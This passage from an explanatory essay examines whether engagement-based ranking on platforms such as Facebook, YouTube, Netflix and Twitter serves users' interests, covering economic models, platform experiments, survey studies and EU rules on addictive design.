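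Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of effort, because the other could win by doing slightly more. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy, each chooses a random level of effort between 0 and 1. A creator who chooses 0.6 wins 60% of the time, so the expected winnings exactly equal the effort. The average results are as follows.

| Platform ranks by | Price of gaming | Quality | Gaming | Enjoyment |
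|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random choice) | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Quality falls when gaming the ranking takes more effort, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort left for anything else. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But in this example users don't benefit from the extra quality, because extra gaming cancels it out, and they are slightly better off when gaming takes more effort.

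Engagement ranking also leaves users worse off here than random recommendations. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to make an effort, so users get the baseline enjoyment of 1. Under engagement ranking, competition between creators leaves users with almost none of that enjoyment. This result depends on users getting some enjoyment from items made without effort, which is plausible for friends' holiday photos, but a good documentary takes effort. If the baseline is zero or below, both systems give users nothing. If users differ in their tolerance, engagement ranking sometimes beats random recommendations.

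Differences in users' tolerance can also make engagement ranking bad for the platform. If users vary enough, each creator aims at one narrow group, has little chance of a large audience and puts little effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. A platform can't observe quality directly, but they suggest that even an imperfect measure based on occasional user ratings might be worth using.

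Their evidence from real posts is weaker than the theory. They used answers from 1,730 Twitter users about the tweets in their feeds, with an author's apparent anger as the measure of gaming and a tweet's likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. But likes are a form of engagement, and people may have liked some of those tweets for their anger, so the correlation could appear even if anger had nothing to do with quality.

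The model also assumes that users know how much they will enjoy an item before they accept it. Users are therefore never disappointed, and none would play a video like clickbait B, which has an enjoyment of −1.

### Honest and dishonest publishers

Cunningham models the case where readers can't tell in advance whether a headline is true. Honest publishers choose the most engaging true headlines, while dishonest publishers choose the most engaging headlines whether or not they are true. The most engaging headlines are therefore more likely than average to be false. Readers learn to distrust headlines that sound too good, but this doesn't remove the false ones.

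In the formal version, a headline promises a reader some value, s. The reader gets s if the publisher is honest and nothing otherwise, and is more likely to click if the expected value is higher. Dishonest publishers can promise anything, so they crowd into whichever promises attract the most clicks. As they do, readers trust those promises less. This continues until every promise that dishonest publishers use has the same expected value, L, so that

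share of headlines promising s that are true = L / s, for any s above L

Suppose honest headlines promise values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and there is one dishonest headline for every four honest ones. Then L is 5.

| Value promised | Share that are true | Expected value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |

These readers are as sceptical as they should be, but a third of the headlines promising more than 5 are still false. If readers ignored all such headlines, they would miss the true ones, and the dishonest publishers would promise less. Scepticism also hurts honest publishers. One with a story worth 10 gets no more clicks than one with a story worth 5, so it has little reason to spend money finding the better story.

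Cunningham argues that traditional newspapers avoid the headlines that would sell best today because those would reduce later sales. On a feed, a misleading headline also makes readers more suspicious of other publishers' headlines, and the publisher responsible suffers only part of that harm. The platform suffers much more of it, so it has a reason to remove false headlines even when they attract clicks.

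### Ranking to keep creators posting

Most people who post on social media do it for pleasure and never expect to be paid. Cunningham thinks Facebook lost good creators to other platforms partly because it let copied posts spread. Leaked analyses from 2019 found that "troll farms" ran many of Facebook's top pages, and that their main tactic was to repost other people's most engaging material.

A platform can account for the future supply of posts in its ranking. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook did this. Suppose two people each see one post a week. Ana's post would give either of them a satisfaction of 0.8, and Ben's would give 0.6. Ana won't post next week whatever happens. Ben will post next week only if somebody responds to his post this week.

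Showing both people Ana's post gives a total of 1.6 and leaves nothing to see next week. Showing one of them Ben's post gives 1.4 this week, but both can see a new post from him next week. If next week counts 0.9 times as much as this week, the new post adds 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, for a total of 2.48. A system that ranks for each user separately would never show one person a weaker post to benefit the other.

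To find creators who post more when they get more feedback, Facebook showed the posts of a randomly chosen 2% of creators to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group, but posted only 0.19% more. Most creators seem to post about as much as they would have anyway. A model trained on the results identified features of those who respond more. When Lada and colleagues split creators by the most informative feature, posting rose by 1.5% (±1.1 percentage points) in one group and by 0.11% in the other, which was not clearly different from zero. Facebook has used such models in its feed ranking.

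The experiment counted posts but didn't measure their quality. Creators who post more when they get more likes may also be the quickest to copy whatever earns likes, so rewarding them could encourage the gaming that Immorlica and colleagues describe. Lada and colleagues say the method could be extended to post quality.

### Do unhappy users make platforms change?

If clickbait drives users away, a platform loses money by promoting it. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender made a version of this argument in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not from hours watched, so it does best by offering what people will pay for. On this view, Netflix's interests differ from its members' only if members spend their money on things they don't want. The engineer also asked what to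 conclude if more members cancelled when Netflix recommended the films they say they want. It would be odd to say that they truly wanted not to have Netflix.

The argument also applies to some extent to free services. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, says in Tech Policy Press's *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Besbes and colleagues also found that a platform can greatly increase user utility while losing little engagement.

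But people do pay for habits they regret. Someone who overestimates their own self-control could keep paying for a feed that makes them worse off. Another commenter told the Netflix engineer that they had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because the recommendations led them to watch more than they wanted. Even when a subscriber has perfect self-control, their decision to stay is only a weak signal of how good the recommendations are. Someone who values a service at $30 a month and pays $10 will stay if its recommendations get somewhat worse, so the service earns nothing extra by serving them better unless it can raise the price or might otherwise lose them to a rival.

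Advertising creates a stronger conflict because its revenue rises with the time users spend on the platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, raising a feed's moreishness from 0 to 0.9 lengthened a visit from 5 items to 14 and cut its enjoyment from 10 to 1. A platform that shows one advertisement per item would earn 2.8 times as much from the moreish feed. A platform that charges for each visit could charge up to 10 for the plain feed but only 1 for the moreish one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) likewise says that engagement ranking fits the business model of platforms funded by advertising.

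A company's interests also differ from those of the teams inside it, whose targets are often short-term engagement. Cunningham gives two further reasons why Facebook was slow to improve the quality of its feed. Predicting clicks is a well-defined problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended, and some engineers consider it paternalistic. Facebook was also afraid of seeming to take sides. In 2016 critics objected to the human judgement behind its list of trending topics, and Facebook then replaced many projects that relied on such judgement with automatic systems. In 2020 it told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality".

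Even a platform that cares only about retention has some reason to favour engagement, because one user's likes and comments give other users something to come back for. An A/B test that measures only each user's own behaviour will not capture this benefit.

### What Google learned about showing more ads

Google's search advertising shows how short tests can mislead a company about its own interests. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe work on "ads blindness", a learned tendency to ignore advertisements, and its opposite, "ads sightedness". Their research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that both depend on the quality of the ads people have seen or clicked, including the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they link to.

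Greg Linden's blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains that showing more ads brings in more money at first. But the extra ads are worse than the ones already on the page, so people gradually look at and click on ads less, and some stop coming back.

Suppose a search page has two ads, each with a 3% chance of a click, so 100 searches produce 6 clicks. Adding two weaker ads lowers the average chance to 2% but raises the total to 8 clicks. A two-week test would favour four ads. If users then learn to ignore ads and the chance of a click falls by 30%, the total drops to 5.6, and the company would have done better with two. To separate this learning from the immediate effect, an experimenter can show the two-ad and four-ad groups the same ads at the end of a long test. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier.

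Google responded by halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages and giving ad quality more weight in the auction that decides which ads appear. The researchers also built a model that predicts long-term effects from early measurements, so not every change needs a long test.

Both sides of the argument can use this study. Google's interests matched its users', and it acted once it knew it was showing too many ads on phones. But even with enormous amounts of data and advertising as its main business, it had been showing twice as many as it later judged best. The finding applies fairly well to clickbait, since misleading thumbnails can teach people to ignore thumbnails. It applies less well to moreish videos, which don't teach people to stop clicking, so a longer test might make them look even better.

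### Three reasons why recommenders might stay misaligned

Vendrov and Nixon start from an economic puzzle. If recommenders that served users' considered interests would make a lot of money, companies should already have built them. They conclude that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Such recommenders aren't worth much to companies.
2. They are very difficult and expensive to build.
3. The solution is a public good, meaning that others could copy it freely, so each company waits for someone else to pay for the research.

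Vendrov and Nixon favour a combination of the second and third. They compare the problem to image recognition. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed the field, but invested heavily after seeing what it could do. If recommenders follow the same pattern, companies will adopt better ones as soon as someone proves that they work and make money. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that moment forward by three years. They also put the chance that their model was badly wrong at about 30%, and later conceded that the evidence of harm was weak.

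Later work at the platforms supports the second reason. Netflix, YouTube, Spotify and Meta have all tried to measure satisfaction or lasting use, and have found it hard. The third reason looks weaker, because these companies paid for the research and published much of it. The first reason deserves more weight than Vendrov and Nixon gave it, at least for platforms that live on advertising. In the example of the moreish feed, the platform knows exactly how to make its users happier, but would lose nearly two thirds of its revenue by doing so. A change in what platforms earn or what the law allows could solve that problem, but research can't.

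### A standard based on long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects researchers with technology policymakers, wants platforms to optimise for "long-term user value". Its *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines this as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The institute considers the settings users choose for themselves the best evidence of those preferences. Failing that, a platform can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions of what other users would have said, but it can't rely on engagement with what it showed them. The institute also wants outside surveys to check whether many users regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

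By this standard, Meta's predicted survey answers would probably count as evidence. Spotify's 60-day listening record would not count by itself, although it is a much better measure than a click. The standard depends on users saying what they want. The Netflix engineer warned that settings often fail because hardly anyone uses them, and people sometimes say in surveys that misinformation was worth their time.

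The institute's *Better Feeds* report also addresses incentives inside companies. It would require platforms to publish the measures they use to judge their recommender teams. Platforms would also have to run "holdout" experiments, in which some users do not receive design changes for at least 12 months, then publish the combined results and allow independent audits. These experiments could detect the slow losses that Google found, and publishing the results would make those losses harder for a company to ignore. The institute has also drafted a model law that, according to *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, would require platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow users' stated preferences.

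### Laws aimed at engaging design

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, restrict feeds that use data about minors to select posts for them, unless a parent consents. The restrictions depend on the data a feed uses, not on its goal, so a feed that used a teenager's history to predict what they would later be glad to have seen could fall under the same restriction as one that used it to maximise watch time.

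Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms open to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the European Commission published guidelines on this duty in July 2025, including advice on recommender systems. The guidelines encourage platforms to give more weight to what minors say they want than to their engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed this but wanted the Commission to require platforms to make long-term user value the goal.

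In July 2026, the EU demanded a "youth mode" without addictive features. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands 'youth mode' to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) lists highly personalised recommender systems among those features, alongside autoplay and infinite scroll. A European Parliament committee has gone further and called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*.

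In September, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the act would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" that their parents set up, for up to an hour a day. This limit would remove a platform's incentive to keep them on for longer, but the platform could still fill the hour with whatever gets the most clicks.

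The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would also protect adults. It would cover social media, video platforms and streaming services (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). It and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the service intended or could reasonably have foreseen that effect (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

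The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law mainly protects such decisions, so this matters for people who scroll through a free feed without buying anything. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

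The main dispute is over whether platforms or users should have to turn off addictive design features. The Commission considered making platforms turn them off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises that decision on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Among people who told the Commission that they supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to stay off until the user turned them on. Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to make an off switch so tiresome to use that people blame the law, as happened with cookie banners.

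In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the autoplay default could have a large effect. If switching off autoplay reduces a feed's moreishness from 0.9 to 0.5, a visit shrinks from 14 items to 6, and its enjoyment rises from 1 to 9. Before starting to watch, the user would therefore want autoplay off. But the platform would lose more than half its advertising revenue from that user, which gives it a strong incentive to make the switch hard to find.

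Even a prominent switch might not change how a platform ranks content. The features that Domínguez de Olazábal names from the proposal, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use, mostly concern how a service presents its content. It is less clear whether ranking by predicted watch time would count as an addictive feature. If it doesn't, a platform could offer every required switch and still rank clickbait first.

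## What experiments show about engagement ranking and satisfaction

Laws against engaging design assume that people would be better off with a different design. Experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen users a different ranking, but the answer depends on what the researchers measure. Most measure how much people use the service and whether they come back. Some ask people whether they want to see what the service shows them, and a few ask about their lives in general.

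### Feeds in time order

The simplest alternative to ranking by engagement is to show the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users this kind of feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on both platforms than users who kept the normal feed. Facebook and Twitter got similar results in their own tests.

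| Test | Length | Effect of time order |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 (partly in time order) | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Retention also falls when platforms don't rank by engagement. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking typically raises the number of people who use a platform each day by 1% to 9% in the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings from a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a time-ordered feed for months or years, and the drops in time spent and retention had persisted.

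A fall in use doesn't show that people liked the old feed better. Suppose the release dates of documentary A, clickbait B and comedy C are unrelated to their appeal, so that time order is effectively random. With the usual continuation probability of 0.7, the viewer plays an average of 0.68 titles per visit in time order, 9% fewer than when the service ranks by appeal, but enjoyment per visit rises from −0.23 to +0.66. If the documentary and the clickbait swapped enjoyment values, plays would fall by the same 9%, but enjoyment would fall from 2.59 to 1.59.

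The fall in retention is better evidence that engagement ranking gives people something they want, since people have little reason to return to a feed that gives them nothing. But time order is a weak comparison, because switching to it may also remove some of the normal ranking's rules against spam, misleading posts and repetition. In the 2020 experiments, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose under time order by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. People may have returned less because they saw more bad posts, rather than because they missed the engaging ones.

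Users with time-ordered feeds also spent some of the time they saved on other engagement-ranked feeds. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. Over three months, that was an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube, or about five minutes a day in total. Switching from one engagement-ranked feed to another may change people's enjoyment very little.

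Switching the algorithm off may not reveal the effects it has already had. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* describes an independent experiment on X whose researchers suspected that early exposure to an algorithm permanently changes how people behave on a site. For example, a user may follow an account because the algorithm recommended it, and then keep seeing its posts in a time-ordered feed.

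These tests also don't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Each test changed what some people saw, while creators kept making posts for an audience that mostly had the old ranking. If creators stopped competing for clicks, the time-ordered feed would contain different posts.

### What happens when platforms demote clickbait

Tests are fairer when they keep the engagement ranking and change only how it treats clickbait. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, and the biggest difference came from dropping the rules against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active on most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts, for example. After two years they were less active than other users.

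YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a group whose ranking YouTube had not changed.

Both results are hard to explain unless people felt disappointment or something similar. If they had enjoyed the clickbait, those who got more of it should have stayed more active. A habit they regretted would also have kept them active. Google saw a similar pattern with advertisements, which people clicked more at first and then learned to ignore.

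The tests also show how easily a platform could reach the wrong decision. Under the earlier formula for total plays, a service makes up for a 0.5% loss in plays per visit if the chance of losing a viewer falls by 0.5% of its value, say from 1% to 0.995%. Detecting that change directly would take tens of millions of people in each group. A three-week test would probably have shown only the loss in plays per visit.

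Both results became public through leaked documents and books about the companies, with little detail, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the size of either long-term effect. Facebook's test also removed several rules at once, so some of the later decline may have been unrelated to clickbait. Platforms also choose which experiments to discuss, and YouTube would have little reason to publicize a test in which demoting clickbait permanently reduced watch time. This selective disclosure is less of a concern for the Facebook finding, because part of it leaked.

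Demoting other material that platforms dislike often has the opposite effect. Cunningham reports that showing less "sensitive" content, such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and extremely partisan politics, often lowers retention. So not everything engaging and disreputable should be treated as clickbait. Someone who follows an angry political account may know what they are getting and come back for more, whatever its effect on others.

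### Returning out of habit

People sometimes keep returning to things they would rather use less. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants who were paid to cut down on social media for a few weeks kept using it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if using it is partly a habit. Others got a tool for limiting their own future screen time and used it to cut their use substantially. The economists fitted a model to these results and attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

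If nearly a third of the time is unwanted, some of the 20% of time that Facebook lost when it showed posts in chronological order may have been time users were glad to get back. But that much unwanted use doesn't mean that social media leaves people worse off overall. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the moreish feed, a user who wants five items would watch about 7.2 if 31% of the viewing were unwanted, and would still get 7.8 of the 10 units of enjoyment that a feed with no pull would give. The comparison is rough because the model and the experiment define unwanted use differently.

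The experiment changed people's incentives and their means of controlling their use, but not the ranking, so it can't separate how much of the 31% comes from the choice of posts and how much from notifications, boredom, or carrying a phone.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

If engagement is a poor guide to enjoyment, a recommender that gets better at producing engagement should eventually stop pleasing people. Netflix ran the largest public test of this. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements were routine, such as new model designs, better data about titles and different weights for plays and thumbs-ups.

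| Measure per member | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |

Members watched more and found more titles that they stuck with or said they liked. The gains held steady or grew over the 60 days. They look small, but they came from only two months of engineering. In Zielnicki and colleagues' simulation, Netflix would lose 4% by going back to matrix factorisation, and the rise in days with a play is about a twentieth of that.

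The average title did slightly worse. Of the titles each member played, the share watched for 30 minutes and the share given a thumbs-up both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. The shares watched for 15 and 45 minutes didn't change measurably, and neither did the balance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Hours also rose by less than plays, so the average play got about 0.25% shorter.

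The new recommendations were not necessarily worse. Suppose a member would have watched one film they had a 90% chance of liking, and a better home page leads them to try a second with a 60% chance. The average chance falls to 75%, but the expected number of films they like rises from 0.9 to 1.5. The Netflix data fit this explanation, because members generally liked the titles they played later in the test less than the ones they played first. The researchers tried to separate these extra plays from cases where a member swapped one title for another, but couldn't tell whether the swaps left members better or worse off.

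An extra film also takes the place of something else, perhaps sleep or a book, and a thumbs-up doesn't take that into account.

The test compares two versions of a Netflix system that already rewarded thumbs-ups and long plays rather than just clicks, so it provides little evidence about services that rank by plays alone. The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, did not report retention. The results do show that on a film service with this kind of ranker, engagement and the number of titles people like can increase together.

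Results may not carry over between films and social feeds. Netflix members pay monthly, choose each title before watching it, and make only a few choices in an evening, while someone scrolling through a feed sees dozens of posts in a few minutes. Music differs from both because people play the same song many times, and a 60-day test would miss much of the boredom in Knight's model.

### Whether people want what the ranking picks

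For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work site in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

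Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, someone comparing a random tweet from each source would prefer the algorithm's about 52% of the time. For political tweets, participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, which corresponds to preferring them only 45% of the time.

The tweets that the algorithm picked also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and a little sadder and more anxious. They made readers happier too, by 0.12 standard deviations. Before the study, Milli and colleagues had correctly predicted the increase in happiness, but they had expected anger, sadness and anxiety to fall. They reasoned that a platform that tests its rankings for retention would end up with one that put people in a good mood.

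Twitter users with the normal feed saw far more posts each day than users with a time-ordered one, but people rated individual posts from the two feeds almost the same. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can use a platform more without being more satisfied with it. A company that measured only use would conclude that its ranking was very successful.

These results also allow a more favourable reading of engagement ranking. The survey made participants read every tweet with equal care, but people normally skip most of their feed and stop at a few tweets. A ranking that supplied one superb tweet in ten could therefore be much better than its average rating suggests. Asking people whether they want to see more tweets like this one also encourages them to give a respectable answer, especially about political anger. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter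 users in general, so the result for political tweets might differ in another sample.

Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. This list contained less anger and more happiness than the algorithm's. It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This exercise can't show that people would enjoy such a feed more, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same ratings that would measure enjoyment. A platform would have to predict those ratings for new posts.

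Platforms can predict people's survey answers, but only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings. One said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. The wording of the survey also matters. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and people tend to give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

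Even rough signals of dislike can help improve ranking. In a 2022 test, Facebook predicted which posts people would dislike, using small signs of rejection such as clicking the cross in the corner of a post, and ranked those posts lower. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%. People use such buttons about 200 times less often than positive reactions, so their value has to come from how informative each use is.

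Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was related to long-term retention, though others were not. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a link. Meta later tested asking people whether they would return, and the result provides a little evidence, as the gain in sessions was only just large enough to detect.

Users' satisfaction with a whole platform hardly changes when its ranking changes. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest changes it has made. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and other measures from large samples showed no significant change or a barely significant one. Most ranking changes are much smaller, so a company that waited for clear evidence from satisfaction surveys would almost never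 get it.

### Why well-being rarely changes

General well-being is even harder to change. To study the same 2018 change, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between them and a group who had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of unfavourable comparison with other people fell by 2%, but well-being did not change. Across published and leaked tests, ranking changes have usually moved such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A change of 0.05 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

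These results make it unlikely that an ordinary change of ranking greatly changes most users' lives within a few months, but they don't show that ranking is harmless. If a feed takes up half an hour a day, making that half hour much better would add only a little to a person's life satisfaction. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. For example, videos about dieting may have no effect on most viewers but seriously harm someone with an eating disorder.

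Changing the order of posts in a feed can affect how people feel in the short term. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds without the platform's help. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes reported less anger and sadness for a while, and those who saw more of these posts reported more of both. The researchers chose the posts for their political content, so we can't learn much about clickbait from the result.

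### Five new rankings on three platforms

The longest independent test so far used the same technique on a larger scale. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. For up to six months around the 2024 election, the 9,386 participants saw either the normal ranking or one of five new ones, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

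Two of the new rankings moved up "bridging" posts, which showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also moved down posts with insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

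The aim was to reduce hostility between the parties, and it worked slightly. The experiment is useful here because participants also answered questions about their previous two weeks on each platform, such as whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or come across something that affected them badly. The table shows the change in minutes per day on each platform and the change in an index of those answers, measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

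| New ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.016 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | −0.064* |
| Posts that both sides would value | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| Added news | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068* |

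Participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit, so some of these changes are proportionally large. The extra 0.48 minutes on X is a rise of about 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's ranking isn't always the best available, even for its own business. An outside team with no access to X's data found a ranking that kept people on X longer and reduced hostility, with no detectable drop in how they rated their experience.

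They also give combined results for all five rankings, but the figures for time should be read with caution. The combined changes in time are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone. On X, for example, the combined result is a gain of 0.32 minutes, while a simple average of the five rankings' results is a gain of only 0.13 minutes.

None of the new rankings improved people's reported experience, and two made it worse. Across all five, the index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user down about 1.5 percentile points. Well-being didn't change, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

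Stray and colleagues don't know why two rankings did worse. Both added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and one put them in place of political posts that people may have wanted. News can be depressing, and a post that challenges people's stereotypes can be unpleasant to read even if it improves their view of their neighbours.

This counts against the idea that any thoughtful alternative would leave users happier than engagement ranking does. But it doesn't test a ranking built for enjoyment, because nobody in the competition tried to build one. The closest was the ranking that chose posts both sides would find "valuable, interesting, and engaging", but a language model judged this for an average Republican and an average Democrat, without input from the person who would see the post.

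The experiment changed feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so participants still saw the normal ranking much of the time. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The extension also delayed everyone's feed by a second or two. Since the comparison group had the same delay and people dropped out at similar rates in every group, neither problem should bias the comparison much, but the people who stayed may be unusually patient.

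### Shah's objection

Arguments over whether recommenders need fixing have often gone beyond this evidence. Vendrov and Nixon opened their essay by calling recommender systems "extremely addictive" and linking them to damaged relationships, weaker thinking and political radicalisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four sources they linked. Two were news articles, which he discounted. Of the remaining two, one was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm and the other was a paper on phones and mental capacity. He asked why anyone should blame recommenders for the effects of phones when email could equally be the cause.

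Shah said he was unconvinced either way about whether recommenders are harmful. He worried that someone who changes a system used by a billion people without a specific problem in mind can't be confident that the change will do more good than harm. He imagined a platform that trained its system on people's considered judgements of what they had watched. If people were bad at such judgements, they might mark down all the "unvirtuous fun", and the service would become so dull that they left.

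Vendrov agreed that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", and a note saying so was added to the essay in October 2021. He still made the narrower claim that some changes, including optimising for people's considered judgements and letting outside researchers study the systems, would be good in most circumstances even if recommenders were doing no particular harm.

Shah's doubts about the broad harms have held up fairly well. Large tests have since found little or no effect of ranking on general well-being over periods of weeks to months. The essay also assumed that better recommenders would improve the time people spend with them by 1%. With 100 million person-years of use a year, that comes to a million years of healthy life annually. No experiment has confirmed or ruled out this estimate, since a 1% improvement in an hour of viewing would be far too small for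 a well-being survey to detect.

The evidence on whether engagement tracks what people want is much better than it was in 2021. The Twitter audit found that the algorithm chose political tweets that users liked less than the newest ones. When Facebook dropped its rules against clickbait for some users, they became more active at first but less active later. After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, its users were less active at first and more active later. Zou and colleagues ran a week-long experiment in which a video service stopped counting short plays as full successes, and the results point the same way with less certainty.

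Two of the five new feeds left people with a slightly worse experience, which supports his warning about well-meant changes. Demoting clickbait would target a specific problem, as he demands. The platforms could identify the kind of post that disappointed people, show less of it, and wait long enough to see whether people came back.
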